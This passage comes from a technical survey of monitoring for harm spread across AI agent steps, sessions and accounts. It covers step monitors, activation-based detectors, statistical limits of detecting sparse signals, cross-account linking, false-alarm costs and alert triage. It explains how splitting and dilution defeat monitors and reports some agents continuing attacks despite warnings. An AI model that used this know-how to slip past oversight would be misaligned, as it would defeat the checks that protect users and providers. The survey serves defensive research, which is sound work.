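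StepGuard, a model with 4 billion parameters, judges each action before the agent carries it out. Its accuracy was 95.7% on one test of single actions and 73.8% on another. In a separate experiment, a version trained on only two of eight sources of risk scored 74.9% on the other six. Training on all eight raised this score only to 76.8%, which means that much of what the model learned from the two sources also applied to the other six.

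On two prompt injection benchmarks, StepGuard reduced the average attack success rate by 77% and the agent's success at ordinary tasks by only 2.8 points. The trade-off was much worse on AgentHarm, where users ask agents for harmful actions. StepGuard reduced the score for malicious behaviour from 22.8 to 3.4, but the share of harmless tasks the agent completed also fell, from 70.9% to 52.8%. No other defence in the comparison had a clearly good balance on AgentHarm either.

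### Stopping in time

*StepSafe* trains a monitor to choose between letting an action proceed, asking for clarification and stopping the agent. Before any sign of risk, only letting the action proceed earns a positive reward. Once the risk is visible, asking for clarification earns the most, and at the last step where the harm is still preventable, only stopping the agent earns a positive reward. Training compares the rewards of several answers the monitor gives at the same point in a run, so a mistake later in the run doesn't count against a correct decision at the start.

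The monitor also learns from its false alarms by writing rules that explain why recurring ones were harmless. Training keeps a rule only if it dismisses at least half of a sample of those alarms and none of the known violations used to check it. Some training runs come in pairs that differ in one permission, recipient, fact about a source, or action. Changing a permission can make the same action safe in one run and unsafe in the other, a contrast that runs don't provide just by sharing a beginning.

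The tests covered 4,033 runs from five existing benchmarks. The recall figures below follow from the published scores.

| Monitor | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 48% | 19% |
| ShieldAgent | 96% | 65% |
| StepGuard | 68% | 22% |
| StepSafe, 4B | 73% | 20% |
| StepSafe, 8B | 80% | 25% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 12% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84% | 18% |

StepSafe did better than the other open monitors when missed harm and false alarms count equally, but it still flagged at least a fifth of the safe runs. These results are far below DriftNet's, probably because the benchmarks come from several sources and contain more kinds of harm. ShieldAgent's high recall came largely from flagging almost everything.

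A second test measured whether the monitor's verdicts depend on the agent's actions or only on its task. It used 327 pairs of runs, each with one safe and one unsafe run on the same task. A monitor that uses only the task must give both runs the same verdict, so it can't get both right. The untrained base model got both runs right in 36% of pairs and flagged both in 55%. The 4B version of StepSafe got both right in 75.5%, flagged both in 16.5% and passed both in 7.3%. The pairs share only 36 tasks, so they provide less independent evidence than their number implies.

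This test measures detection of joint harm more directly than overall accuracy does, but an unsafe run may still contain one action that is obviously bad on its own. The 4B version failed to intervene by the last preventable step in 27.6% of the unsafe runs. It sometimes intervened two or more steps early, which prevents the harm but may be a false alarm that happened to occur in a harmful run.

### Adding up changes inside the model

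A detector can also use the agent's own internal activations. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, proposed a monitor called DART that measures how these activations change whenever a message or tool result arrives. Write hᵢ for the activations before item i arrives and hᵢ₊₁ for those afterwards. DART projects the change onto a direction u that separates harmful from harmless changes, and adds up the results:

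A = Σ (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ)·u.

An item's score can depend on the items before it, as with self-attention between items, because hᵢ depends on everything the model has read so far. This differs from the sum of item scores that fails on the agent's four actions, though the two look similar.

The simple version of this sum fails because harmless steps don't score exactly zero. In one model, Qwen3-8B, they averaged about −6 on one benchmark. If a harmful step scoring +20 follows five harmless steps that each score −6, the total falls to −30 and then rises to −10. DART uses the highest total in the run, which is still the −6 after the first step, so the attack doesn't change the result.

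Wang and colleagues correct for this drift by removing from u the average harmless change and the main directions in which harmless changes vary. In a diagnostic test on Qwen3-8B, the correction lowered the AUC for single steps from 0.83 to 0.72 but raised the AUC for whole runs from 0.41 to 0.86. A detector that is worse at judging items can therefore be much better at judging groups, because small errors in each step add up over many steps.

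They tested the corrected monitor on six models with two benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Steps that advance the attack | Attacks caught | Harmless runs flagged | Attacks that succeed without DART | With DART |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-AgentRisk | All user turns | 100% | 12% on average | 84% | 25% |
| ASEval | About a quarter | 60–85% | 0% | 97% | 52% |

MT-AgentRisk splits a harmful task into turns that are permissible one at a time, so it is closer to joint harm than ASEval is. It also seems easy, because even the uncorrected direction had an AUC of at least 0.99 on every model. Its harmful and harmless conversations use the same tools, but they may differ in subject. ASEval inserts harmful instructions into ordinary runs, so a judge might recognise some of the inserted steps as harmful on their own. There were no false alarms on ASEval, which is encouraging, but with only about 40 harmless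 runs per model, a true false-positive rate of 7% would still produce none about one time in twenty.

DART can also indicate where the problem arose. On ASEval, the highest-scoring step was an inserted one 78 to 83% of the time for five of the six models, compared with 22 to 30% by chance. But when several steps together cause the harm, the highest score identifies only one of them.

When DART detects an attack, it adds a reminder that identifies the suspicious step and instructs the agent not to continue. On MT-AgentRisk, it detected every attack, but a quarter still succeeded because some models continued despite the reminder. Blocking the next action would be a stronger response, but false alarms would then stop more harmless work. DART also needs access to the agent's activations, which an outside monitor of a closed model doesn't have.

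### Learning which behaviour is costly

The detectors that label steps need somebody to supply those labels. SafeMIL (2025) instead applies multiple-instance learning to whole runs marked as undesirable, where nobody has identified the steps at fault. It learns a penalty for each combination of a situation and an action. An agent that learns by imitating recorded behaviour can then avoid the actions with high penalties.

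Such a cost can represent joint harm only if the description of the situation includes the relevant earlier steps. If the description covers only what is on the agent's screen, emailing an outsider has the same cost whether or not the agent has read the customer records, and adding up the costs leads to the same contradiction as adding up item scores. If it also records what the agent has read, SafeMIL is in effect scoring prefixes instead of single steps, and the cost can represent the leak.

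SafeMIL suits accumulated harm better, because small costs can add up over a run. But it is designed to produce an agent that behaves more safely, not to detect harm, so a good result doesn't show how many harmful combinations its learned cost would catch in someone else's runs.

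## What happens when the pieces are deliberately spread out?

The tests so far started with the right items already in one group. People who expect monitoring can make detection harder. *Splitting* spreads the pieces of a harmful task over turns, sessions or accounts, which can leave the defender with no group to judge. *Dilution* mixes the pieces with many harmless items, which weakens the evidence within a group.

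### Five weak signs in a long history

Suppose a detector scores every item in a user's history. Harmless items score 0 on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and five pieces of a harmful task score 2 on average. A score of 2 is slightly suspicious, but about one in 44 harmless items scores higher.

The five pieces raise the sum of the scores by 10. If the scores are independent, chance variation in the sum has a standard deviation of √n for a history of n items. Measured in these standard deviations, the strength of the signal is

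5 × 2 / √n = 10/√n.

This is 2.0 for 25 items but only 0.5 for 400. Making the history four times as long halves the signal.

The maximum has a different problem, which is that the highest score among harmless items rises by chance as the number of items grows. It grows roughly as √(2 ln n), which is 2.5 for 25 items and 3.5 for 400, though typical values at these sizes are about half a point lower. The table shows the recall of both rules when the defender sets the threshold to flag 5% of harmless histories.

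| Items in the history | Signal in the sum | Recall of the sum | Recall of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.0 | 64% | 67% |
| 100 | 1.0 | 26% | 44% |
| 400 | 0.5 | 13% | 26% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 6% | 9% |

The maximum does better in long histories, but with 10,000 items neither rule is much better than flagging 5% of users at random.

Dilution works only because harmless scores vary. If every harmless item scored exactly 0, adding 10,000 of them would change nothing. A more precise item scorer therefore helps defend against dilution, since halving the noise offsets a history four times as long. The calculation assumes independent scores, which is optimistic. A toxicologist's messages may all score a little high, and in a long history these excesses add up to a large false signal.

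### Where no test works

Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, studied how rare and how weak such signs can be before every test fails. They describe rarity by a number β and strength by a number r. Out of n items, a share n^(−β) have raised scores, and the size of the shift is √(2r ln n). When β is between 1/2 and 1, detection is possible for large n only if r is above this boundary:

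- r = β − 1/2, for β up to 3/4
- r = (1 − √(1 − β))², for β above 3/4

Below the boundary, even the best possible test does little better than guessing when n is large, because its miss rate and false-positive rate add up to nearly 1.

The second formula can be explained by comparing the largest harmful and harmless scores. The largest of k scores shifted by μ is roughly μ + √(2 ln k), and it stands out only if it exceeds the largest harmless score, √(2 ln n). For five pieces with a shift of 2, the largest shifted score is roughly 3.8. The largest harmless score reaches 3.8 at about 1,300 items, so by this approximation no test can reliably find the five pieces in a much longer history.

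The second formula gives the boundary for the maximum over the whole range, so the maximum is as good as any test when the signs are very rare. When they are more common, it needs a larger shift than the best test. A sum fails throughout the range because its chance variation hides the effect of fewer than √n shifted items. The table applies the formulas to a million items, where √n is 1,000.

| Shifted items in a million | Shift needed by the best test | Shift needed by the maximum |
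|---|---|---|
| 501 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 251 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 63 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 |

*Higher criticism* is a test that reaches the best boundary without knowing β or r in advance. It counts how many items score above a threshold, compares the count with what chance would produce, and repeats this for many thresholds. Call an item significant at level α if only a share α of harmless items score as high. The test then computes

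HC = max over α of √n × (share of items significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

Donoho and Jin ran a simulation with a million items, 1,000 of which had scores shifted by 2.04. Summing all the scores gives a signal of 2.0 standard deviations. About 23 harmless items, give or take 5, would score above a threshold of 4.07 by chance, and the shifted items add about 21 more. This excess is 4.3 standard deviations, more than twice the signal in the sum. The best threshold here is about twice the shift, because shifted items make up a larger share of the scores that far out. Higher criticism finds such a threshold automatically, but it needs a somewhat larger excess because it tries many thresholds.

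These results apply to very large n, and close to the boundary the number of items needed can be enormous. Five pieces among 400 items are on the detectable side, yet the maximum caught them only 26% of the time. *Distribution-Free Tests for Sparse Heterogeneous Mixtures* (2013) points out that higher criticism also requires the defender to know how harmless scores are distributed. This is hard for user histories, because a nurse and a novelist have different harmless scores. *Statistical Limits of Sparse Mixture Detection* (2021) reports that higher criticism is optimal for many other kinds of noise, but that it is unclear whether it can be adapted to items described by several numbers, such as text vectors.

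All these tests also need each piece to be at least slightly suspicious, so they can't detect pieces that are harmful together but individually score exactly like harmless items.

### Keeping each user's most suspicious prompts

*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a provider can detect dangerous questions that a user has divided into harmless-looking ones. The harmful prompts came from questions that well-guarded models refuse, and the safe prompts came from dividing questions that those models answer, so the safe prompts are good hard negatives. Some of the harmful prompts may be just as innocent when read alone, so a perfect score on single prompts may be impossible.

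Llama Guard 3 had an AUC of 0.60 on single prompts without extra training, and 0.76 after training on a fifth of the prompts. The same training gave an AUC of 0.89 on ordinary jailbreak prompts, which are easier to recognise one at a time.

The team then moved from judging prompts to judging users. The simplest method gives a model the latest prompts in a user's history, but earlier pieces drop out once enough harmless prompts follow them. The team instead used a buffer that keeps the user's 30 most suspicious prompts, however old, and gives them to a model to read together. With histories of 10 to 400 prompts, the buffer raised the AUC of the tuned Llama Guard only from 0.76 to 0.79, but it raised that of Llama-3-70B, a larger model, from 0.71 to 0.86. The larger model was much better at connecting prompts, although it was worse at judging them singly.

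Dilution still caused many false alarms. The table shows precision when the threshold is low enough to reach 90% recall.

| Share of harmful prompts | Precision, single prompts | Precision, buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 16% | 19% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 14% |
| 1 in 4,000 | under 0.1% | 17% |

The columns aren't fully comparable, because the buffer classifies users rather than single prompts. The precision for single prompts falls mainly because harmful prompts become rarer, as it would for almost any detector. The buffer's precision doesn't collapse in this way, but more than four out of five of its flags are wrong at every level of dilution. Brown and colleagues conclude that harmless prompts can still raise the false-positive rate considerably for all the classifiers they tried.

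A buffer can also lose part of a combination. In the earlier example of five pieces with a shift of 2, about 3.5 of them on average would be among the 30 highest scores in a history of 400 items, and all five would be there about 16% of the time. In a history of 4,000 items, the average falls to 1.6, and all five remain in fewer than one case in 200. The pieces that remain are enough to notice an accumulation of weak signs, but not to recognise a harmful plan that makes sense only when every part is present.

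### Reading many sessions together

A model with a long context window could instead read everything. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested this on CSTM-Bench, a benchmark of attacks spread over an agent's sessions. It compared three setups, in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged each session separately, read the full log of user messages in order, or read a memory of up to 50 entries that favours unusual messages.

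The benchmark has two versions, each with 26 attacks, 14 ordinary harmless scenarios and 14 hard negatives. In the first version, every attack has at least one session that the single-session judge flags. The second, "cross-session" version rewords many of those sessions so that they look harmless on their own. The harmless scenarios are the same in both.

| What the model reads | Attacks caught, first version | Attacks caught, cross-session version | Ordinary scenarios flagged | Hard negatives flagged |
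|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| Full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| 50-entry memory | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The first two readers lost about half of their recall, even though the full log contained every message. The longest log filled only 15% of the model's context window, so the model didn't run out of space. In six cross-session scenarios, the single-session judge still found a suspicious session, but the model missed the attack when it read all the sessions together. Chen and colleagues found the same weakness when they hid harmful passages in long harmless texts.

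The memory held up better, with recall falling from 96% to 73%. But its lead over the full log was smaller in the cases closest to joint harm, the 12 cross-session attacks in which the judge flagged no session. The memory caught six of these and the full log caught five. In the other 14, where at least one session still looked suspicious, the memory caught 13 and the full log caught eight. The memory therefore helped mainly by preserving visible warning signs, rather than by helping the model connect invisible ones.

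It's also unclear how much this advantage comes from discarding harmless messages. The attack scenarios in the first version have only 22 to 40 messages each, so a memory with 50 entries could hold something from every message. Its ranking, its merging of similar entries and its different prompt may matter more. Thousands of harmless messages would be a harder test of the memory.

The benchmark has only 54 scenarios per version, and all the conversations are synthetic. The 95% confidence intervals for recall on the cross-session version overlap, at roughly 54 to 86% for the memory and 32 to 68% for the full log. Claude models did both the reading and the rewording, and Azarafrooz did not try to improve the first-draft prompts. Another company's model might detect signs that Claude models all tend to miss.

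### When one account looks ordinary

So far the defender has had the whole history of one user. To assemble that history, a provider needs a *linking key*, an identifier such as an account that determines which items belong together. The buffer relies on a stable account for each user. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) keeps a checklist of capabilities for each user ID and likewise assumes that nobody splits activity across accounts.

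If somebody does, there is a limit on what any detector can achieve by looking at one account. Let P be the distribution of activity in ordinary accounts and Q the distribution in accounts that each carry out one share of a harmful task. A detector flags some set A of possible histories. Its false-positive rate is P(A) and its recall is Q(A). The *total variation distance* between P and Q, written TV, is the largest value that Q(A) − P(A) can take for any set A. It follows that

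recall ≤ false-positive rate + TV.

If TV is 0.05 and the provider accepts a false-positive rate of 1%, recall can't exceed 6%. The AUC can't exceed 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, which is about 0.55. If the shares look exactly like ordinary use, TV is 0 and a detector flags harmful and harmless accounts equally often.

A larger model or more labels can't overcome this limit, because it applies to every possible rule. The provider has to observe more. It could use other information about the account, such as how its owner pays or when it is active, which might separate P from Q, or it could join accounts.

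### Joining accounts

Suppose each account in a campaign gives a signal of only 0.2 standard deviations. If the signals are independent and the provider joins m of these accounts, the total signal is 0.2 × √m. The table shows the result for normally distributed scores.

| Accounts joined | Total signal | TV | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.08 | 1.7% |
| 25 | 1.0 | 0.38 | 9% |
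| 100 | 2.0 | 0.68 | 37% |
| 400 | 4.0 | 0.95 | 95% |

Joining the accounts' histories can help even more when the harm comes from a combination of actions. If one account reads the customer records and another emails an outsider, each may look ordinary, and only the joined history contains the leak.

But the provider has to know which accounts to join. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, which is too many to test, so the provider needs some sign that two accounts are connected.

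Joining unrelated accounts to a campaign dilutes the signal again. If the provider joins the campaign's 100 accounts with 300 innocent ones, the signal is 100 × 0.2/√400, or 1.0, and recall falls from 37% to 9%. If the provider flags the group anyway, it puts 300 innocent people under suspicion.

Wrong joins can also create combinations that nobody intended. A couple who share a payment card may each take one of the pharmacist's two medicines, and their joined purchases look like one dangerous prescription. The problem grows quickly with group size. Suppose a rule flags any account or group that has three particular capabilities, and each capability occurs independently in 1% of ordinary accounts. Only one account in a million would have all three, but about 25% of groups of 100 unrelated accounts would. A rule that works for single accounts can therefore be useless for large groups, such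 as everyone behind a university's internet address.

### Joining accounts by what they ask

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that links accounts by the content of their requests instead of by identity. An ordinary monitor first gives each request a suspicion score. The system then turns the request into a vector and places it in a cluster with similar requests from other accounts. If the request is suspicious enough, or if several moderately suspicious ones are in the cluster, a language model reads the cluster's most suspicious requests together and decides whether they belong to a campaign.

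The test used simulated traffic in which cyberattack tasks were spread across accounts and mixed with ordinary work by coding and web agents. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor blocked at least one of its harmful requests.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the harmful traffic | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 times the harmful traffic | Across accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
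| 100 times the harmful traffic | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 times the harmful traffic | Across accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Joining accounts helped at both levels, but recall fell as harmless traffic grew. Real traffic could easily contain far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Joining accounts reduced false alarms more at higher recall. To catch 85% of campaigns with 100 times as much harmless traffic, the joined monitor had to block 4.3% of harmless conversations, compared with 9.0% for the ordinary monitor. About 99% of requests had almost no extra delay, because the second model reads only a few of them.

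The ordinary monitor caught over half the campaigns, so many of them must have included a request that looked suspicious on its own. In each row, one percentage is a share of campaigns and the other is a share of conversations. If a campaign had 20 conversations, a monitor that blocked 1.5% of conversations at random would still catch about a quarter of campaigns. This effect makes recall look better than it would for single conversations, but it applies to both monitors, so the comparison between them is fair.

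This project also gives some direct evidence about bad joins. Six people spent two months trying to defeat successive versions of the monitor. In an early version, ambiguous requests stayed in the clusters for too long and caused many false alarms, so the team removed duplicates and showed the second model only the most suspicious requests. They also found that pieces of one campaign could end up in neighbouring clusters, so the final version compares each request with several related clusters. The paper gives no separate false-positive rate for wrongly joined accounts, so how often they cause false alarms is still unknown.

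Although it wasn't designed to, the monitor also caught repeated jailbreak attempts, because people reuse variants of the same attempt under different user IDs. Content is useful for linking a campaign's parts when they are similar, but less so for a true combination, whose parts may have nothing in common. For instance, reading records and sending an email could easily fall into different clusters.

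Providers can also make accounts harder to replace. Brown and colleagues (2025) suggest stronger identity or payment checks. They add that opening and rotating many accounts costs money and may produce a pattern that providers can detect.

### What providers report

Providers already act on groups of accounts and sessions. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which the attackers gave its coding agent small tasks that each seemed innocent. According to Brown and colleagues, the company identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate agent sessions. Anthropic banned the accounts involved but didn't say how the attackers had spread their activity across identities. The distillation campaigns it reported in 2026 used hundreds of coordinated accounts, so at least in those cases it could link activity across accounts.

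Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, influence operations, surveillance and fraud. The company says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards and shared intelligence with authorities and industry partners where appropriate. Sharing could matter when someone splits up a harmful task, because they can also divide it between providers so that no single company has all the pieces.

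OpenAI announced on 8 October 2026 that it had banned two clusters of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The Russian operators mainly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them using it to create campaign material. Reports to a superior are ordinary office work, but these were part of an influence operation because of the organisation behind them.

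These cases show that providers can sometimes reassemble a divided operation, but they can't be used to estimate recall, the share of such operations that providers detect. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel it has identified, not as typical misuse, and a list of discovered campaigns leaves out any whose pieces nobody linked.

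## What do false alarms, delay and stored histories cost?

A provider that checks all its traffic mostly checks harmless conversations, and even a good detector flags some of them. Suppose a provider handles a million conversations a day, 100 of them harmful, and its detector has the recall of 92.1% and false-positive rate of 2.8% that Hu and colleagues measured for their two-level encoder. It flags 92 of the harmful conversations and about 28,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. About one flagged conversation in 305 is harmful, a precision of 0.33%. Reading each day's flagged conversations at six minutes each would take about 350 people a full working day.

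If π is the base rate, R the recall and F the false-positive rate, then

precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F).

Half the alarms are right when true and false alarms are equally common, so the false-positive rate F must be πR/(1 − π), where π is the base rate and R is recall. The table keeps recall at 92.1% and varies only the base rate.

| Share of conversations that are harmful | Precision at a 2.8% false-positive rate | False-positive rate at which half the alarms are right |
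|---|---|---|
| 41.7% (the test set) | 95.9% | 66% |
| 1% | 25% | 0.93% |
| 0.1% | 3.2% | 0.092% |
| 0.01% (100 in a million) | 0.33% | 0.0092% |

The provider in the example needs a false-positive rate about 300 times lower than its current one. The test contained only 8,182 safe conversations, too few to confirm such a low rate. Confirming it with 95% confidence would take about 32,500 safe conversations with no false alarms.

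Raising the threshold reduces both false alarms and recall. If the scores of harmful and harmless conversations follow normal distributions with equal spread, the measured rates imply that recall would drop to about 22% at the threshold where half the alarms are correct.

Test sets rarely show how low a detector's precision can be when attacks are rare. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026) audited eleven evaluations. Attacks or other anomalies made up 16 to 86% of the test samples, and none of the evaluations varied that share. The team then trained a simple detector with an AUC of 0.879. Its precision was 7.6% when 2% of runs were attacks and 0.4% when 0.1% were. Precision also depended on the kind of harmless run. At the 2% level, it was 11.7% if all the harmless runs were ordinary and 3.9% if they were all hard negatives,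 which are harmless runs that resemble attacks.

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) recommends reporting precision for a range of plausible base rates, because providers rarely know the true one. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, reports it for three base rates, using the pessimistic end of the confidence interval for recall and for false positives. A provider can also raise the base rate by checking only at important moments, such as when an agent is about to make a payment.

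### Checking the same conversation many times

The sum above assumes one check per conversation. A detector that runs after every turn has many chances to raise a false alarm. If it wrongly flags 0.5% of turns and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 20 turns is

1 − 0.995²⁰ = 9.5%.

Errors within a conversation are usually correlated, which lowers this figure. In the extreme case, the detector flags either every turn of a harmless conversation or none, so only 0.5% of conversations get a false alarm. In an intermediate case, 5% of conversations are about sensitive subjects, and the detector wrongly flags 10% of their turns but no others. It still wrongly flags 0.5% of turns on average, but 4.4% of conversations get a false alarm. These alarms all fall on people discussing sensitive subjects, and 88% of those conversations get at least one.

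Real monitors show the effect. Abbasi and colleagues tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt that asks a language model whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user didn't set. AlignmentCheck flags a run if it flags any step. With Llama 3.3 70B, it flagged 85% of the attacked runs on one benchmark, but also 22% of the harmless ones. Repeated checks could also explain why Azarafrooz's single-session judge raised false alarms on 3 of 14 ordinary scenarios. Each scenario had roughly 17 sessions, so a false-alarm rate of 1.4% per session would have been enough if the errors were independent.

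The simplest remedy is to calibrate on whole conversations. The provider records the highest score in each harmless conversation, then sets one threshold so that only the permitted share of these maxima exceed it. In *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) prove that this works for AI-generated video detectors that score a clip piece by piece. The proof doesn't assume that errors are independent. A running maximum never falls, so the detector raises an alarm at some point if and only if the final maximum exceeds the threshold.

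Setting a separate threshold for each turn doesn't give the same protection against false alarms, even if each threshold has the right false-positive rate for its turn. Early thresholds are lower, so a conversation can cross one of them and still end below the final threshold.

The single threshold, set for a false-positive rate of 5%, gave rates of 3.9 to 4.1% on data like the calibration data, but 6.8% on another dataset. A provider's false-positive rate would also exceed its target if its users started having longer conversations. Taking the maximum was also the least accurate way of combining scores that Cakiroglu and colleagues tried.

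Another method accumulates evidence. It starts with E = 1 and, after each turn, multiplies E by how many times likelier that turn's score is in a harmful conversation than in a harmless one, given the earlier turns. In harmless conversations, the expected value of E never exceeds 1. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) gives the resulting guarantee, known as Ville's inequality:

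P(E ever reaches 1/α) ≤ α.

This holds no matter how often the provider checks E. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that a lower threshold is enough if the provider fixes the maximum number of checks in advance. Cumulative-sum rules also add up evidence over time, but the total never falls below zero.

The guarantee depends on correct likelihoods. A detector that treats correlated turns as independent counts the same evidence several times. A stricter limit on false alarms also delays detection. If E doubles at every turn of an attack, an alarm with α = 1% comes at turn 7. With α = 0.0092%, E has to reach about 10,900, which takes until turn 14.

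### When an alarm comes too late

*Detection delay* is the time between the moment a group becomes harmful and the first alarm, measured in turns, actions or minutes. It is negative if the alarm comes first. Joint harm can leave little time for a useful alarm, as with the pharmacist's two medicines. There is nothing to flag while the customer has only the first medicine, and once the pharmacist has handed over the second, an alarm is too late to stop the combination from leaving the shop. The detector therefore has to judge the proposed item together with the history before anyone acts on it.

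Warning earlier means predicting what somebody will do next. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tested language models on this task with a base rate of 8%, far higher than in the example above. No model both caught at least 75% of the harmful cases and had a precision of at least 70%.

A chatbot provider can also choose whether to check before or after the model writes its reply. Checking first avoids generating a reply that nobody should see, but the reply may contain the clearest evidence. *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) compared both options. On jailbreaks written by people, against a chatbot instructed to comply easily, the detector that read the reply stopped 5% of harmless conversations and let 47% of attacks reach the user. The detector that read only the prompts and earlier replies let 58% of attacks continue past the first malicious prompt. These two attack figures measure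 slightly different failures. On generated attacks, the two options did about equally well.

*Conf-Guard* also guarantees at least a probability γ of stopping a new attack before the user sees harmful content, if the attack is of the same kind as those used to set the threshold. It collects n attack conversations, marks the first harmful reply in each, and chooses the least strict threshold that stops at least a share γ(n + 1)/n of them before the user sees that reply. Guaranteeing 99% takes at least 99 attack conversations, because with fewer the required share exceeds 1 and the rule stops every conversation at the start.

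The guarantee covers misses but not false alarms, so even a useless score satisfies it by stopping nearly everyone. When Zhang and colleagues tested attack strategies missing from the calibration data, the guarantee held in most cases but not all.

Average delay can be misleading because it usually leaves out missed attacks. Suppose one detector catches 50 of 100 attacks, each after two turns. Another catches the same 50 just as fast, and 40 more after eight turns. The second is better, but its average delay is 4.7 turns instead of two. A fairer report gives the share of all attacks, including missed ones, caught before the harm and by each later turn. It should also state the false-positive rate for whole conversations, since a detector that flags everything at turn 1 has no delay.

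Azarafrooz's benchmark defines measures of how early attacks are caught, including the share caught before the harmful act and the share caught before a quarter or half of the pieces have arrived. But in the published results, the share caught before the harmful act always equals the share caught at all. The model that reads the full log gives one verdict at the end, and the scoring then counts every piece of the attack as detected. Most attack types also have no marked harmful act, so for them the measure only records whether the model found the attack. The results therefore don't show whether an alarm would have come in time.

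### What analysts can handle

Security teams have long received more alarms than they can read. Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, measured how many attacks a team can find if it accepts at most ten false alarms a day. The study simulated a company with 200 employees, 35 log sources and about 415,000 events a day. It included 26 types of attack, whose traces could be spread over several systems. Fixed signatures of known bad behaviour found 73% of the attacks but raised 4,640 false alarms a day, and they found no attacks when limited to ten false alarms a day.

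The better systems combined weak signals into a risk score for each person, device or service, and every new signal raised that score by the noisy-OR rule. Giving less weight to rules that fire often limited the build-up of small harmless scores and cut false alarms from 290 to 30 a day at the same recall.

Canale then let each signal also raise the risk of linked identities, such as the owner of a suspicious device. Recall within the limit rose from 62% to 81% for attacks that crossed several layers of the company's systems, but only from 63% to 66% for attacks within one layer. The links therefore helped most where the evidence was spread out, as it is in joint harm. The simulation probably overstates this method's benefit because it recorded every link between identities. On real login records from a single source, the systems found attackers only once, even with 100 false alarms a day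 allowed.

When the number of people and events grew tenfold, recall within ten false alarms a day fell from 62% to 32% for one of the systems. Recall fell because the analysts' list stayed just as short while the harmless activity that could fill it also grew tenfold. Computing power wasn't the cause, since the computation needed per event hardly changed.

A language model can read the alerts first and close those it considers harmless. In one two-day simulation, 39 attacks had at least one alert before the model read them:

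| Filter | False alarms per day | Detected attacks left with no alert |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, allowed to close only lower-risk alerts and only with high confidence | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

Gemini 4 removed about 90% of the false alarms but also 31% of the attacks. If a filter had the same effect on the million conversations, about 2,800 false alarms and 63 or 64 correct alarms would remain. Precision would rise from 0.33% to about 2.2%, but reviewers would still find only one harmful conversation in every 45 they read.

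Limiting what the model could decide helped more when the earlier stages were better. In Canale's complete system, the riskiest alerts went straight to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close others only with high confidence. Over three simulations, false alarms fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day, and the system lost no detected attacks. In three new simulations, the model dismissed four of the 128 detected attacks. Detection was the larger weakness, finding only 17% of attacks of types held back from rule tuning.

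Responding automatically, without waiting for an analyst, was faster but less accurate. Automatic responses contained 17 attacks after a median of 8.9 minutes, while human review of every alert contained 32 after 28.7 minutes. Two of the 16 automatic actions each day affected harmless activity.

### Computing costs

If the million conversations are as long as those in Hu and colleagues' test, reading each one once means processing about two billion tokens a day. A language model that rereads the whole conversation after every turn processes about five times as many, because the conversations average 9.3 turns and the model reads n(n + 1)/2 turns instead of n for a conversation of n equally long turns.

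The model can avoid much of this repetition if it can reuse its computations for text that hasn't changed. Reuse works only up to the first difference, so the order of the stored items matters. In Azarafrooz's 50-entry memory, a new message can push others down the ranking. On average, the opening sequence that stayed the same from one check to the next contained only 44% of the entries. Keeping old entries in place and adding new ones at the end would reduce the computation needed for each check.

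Most systems save money by running a cheap detector first. If the detector costs C₁ per case and passes a share q of cases to a model that costs C₂ per case, the average cost is C₁ + qC₂. In Canale's simulation, language models cost $0.0008 to $0.009 per alert, while the other detectors cost less than $0.0003 per million events. The models processed only 85 alerts a day. At the same prices, one model call for each of a million daily conversations would cost $800 to $9,000 a day.

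A larger second model helps only if it is better than the first model on the cases it receives. When Cakiroglu and colleagues passed 15% of video clips to a larger model, accuracy rose from 75% to 78%. Passing on 89% reduced accuracy to 69%, because the larger model overturned many correct decisions. To detect joint harm, the first model also has to check groups, or it may discard half of a harmful combination.

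### Keeping histories

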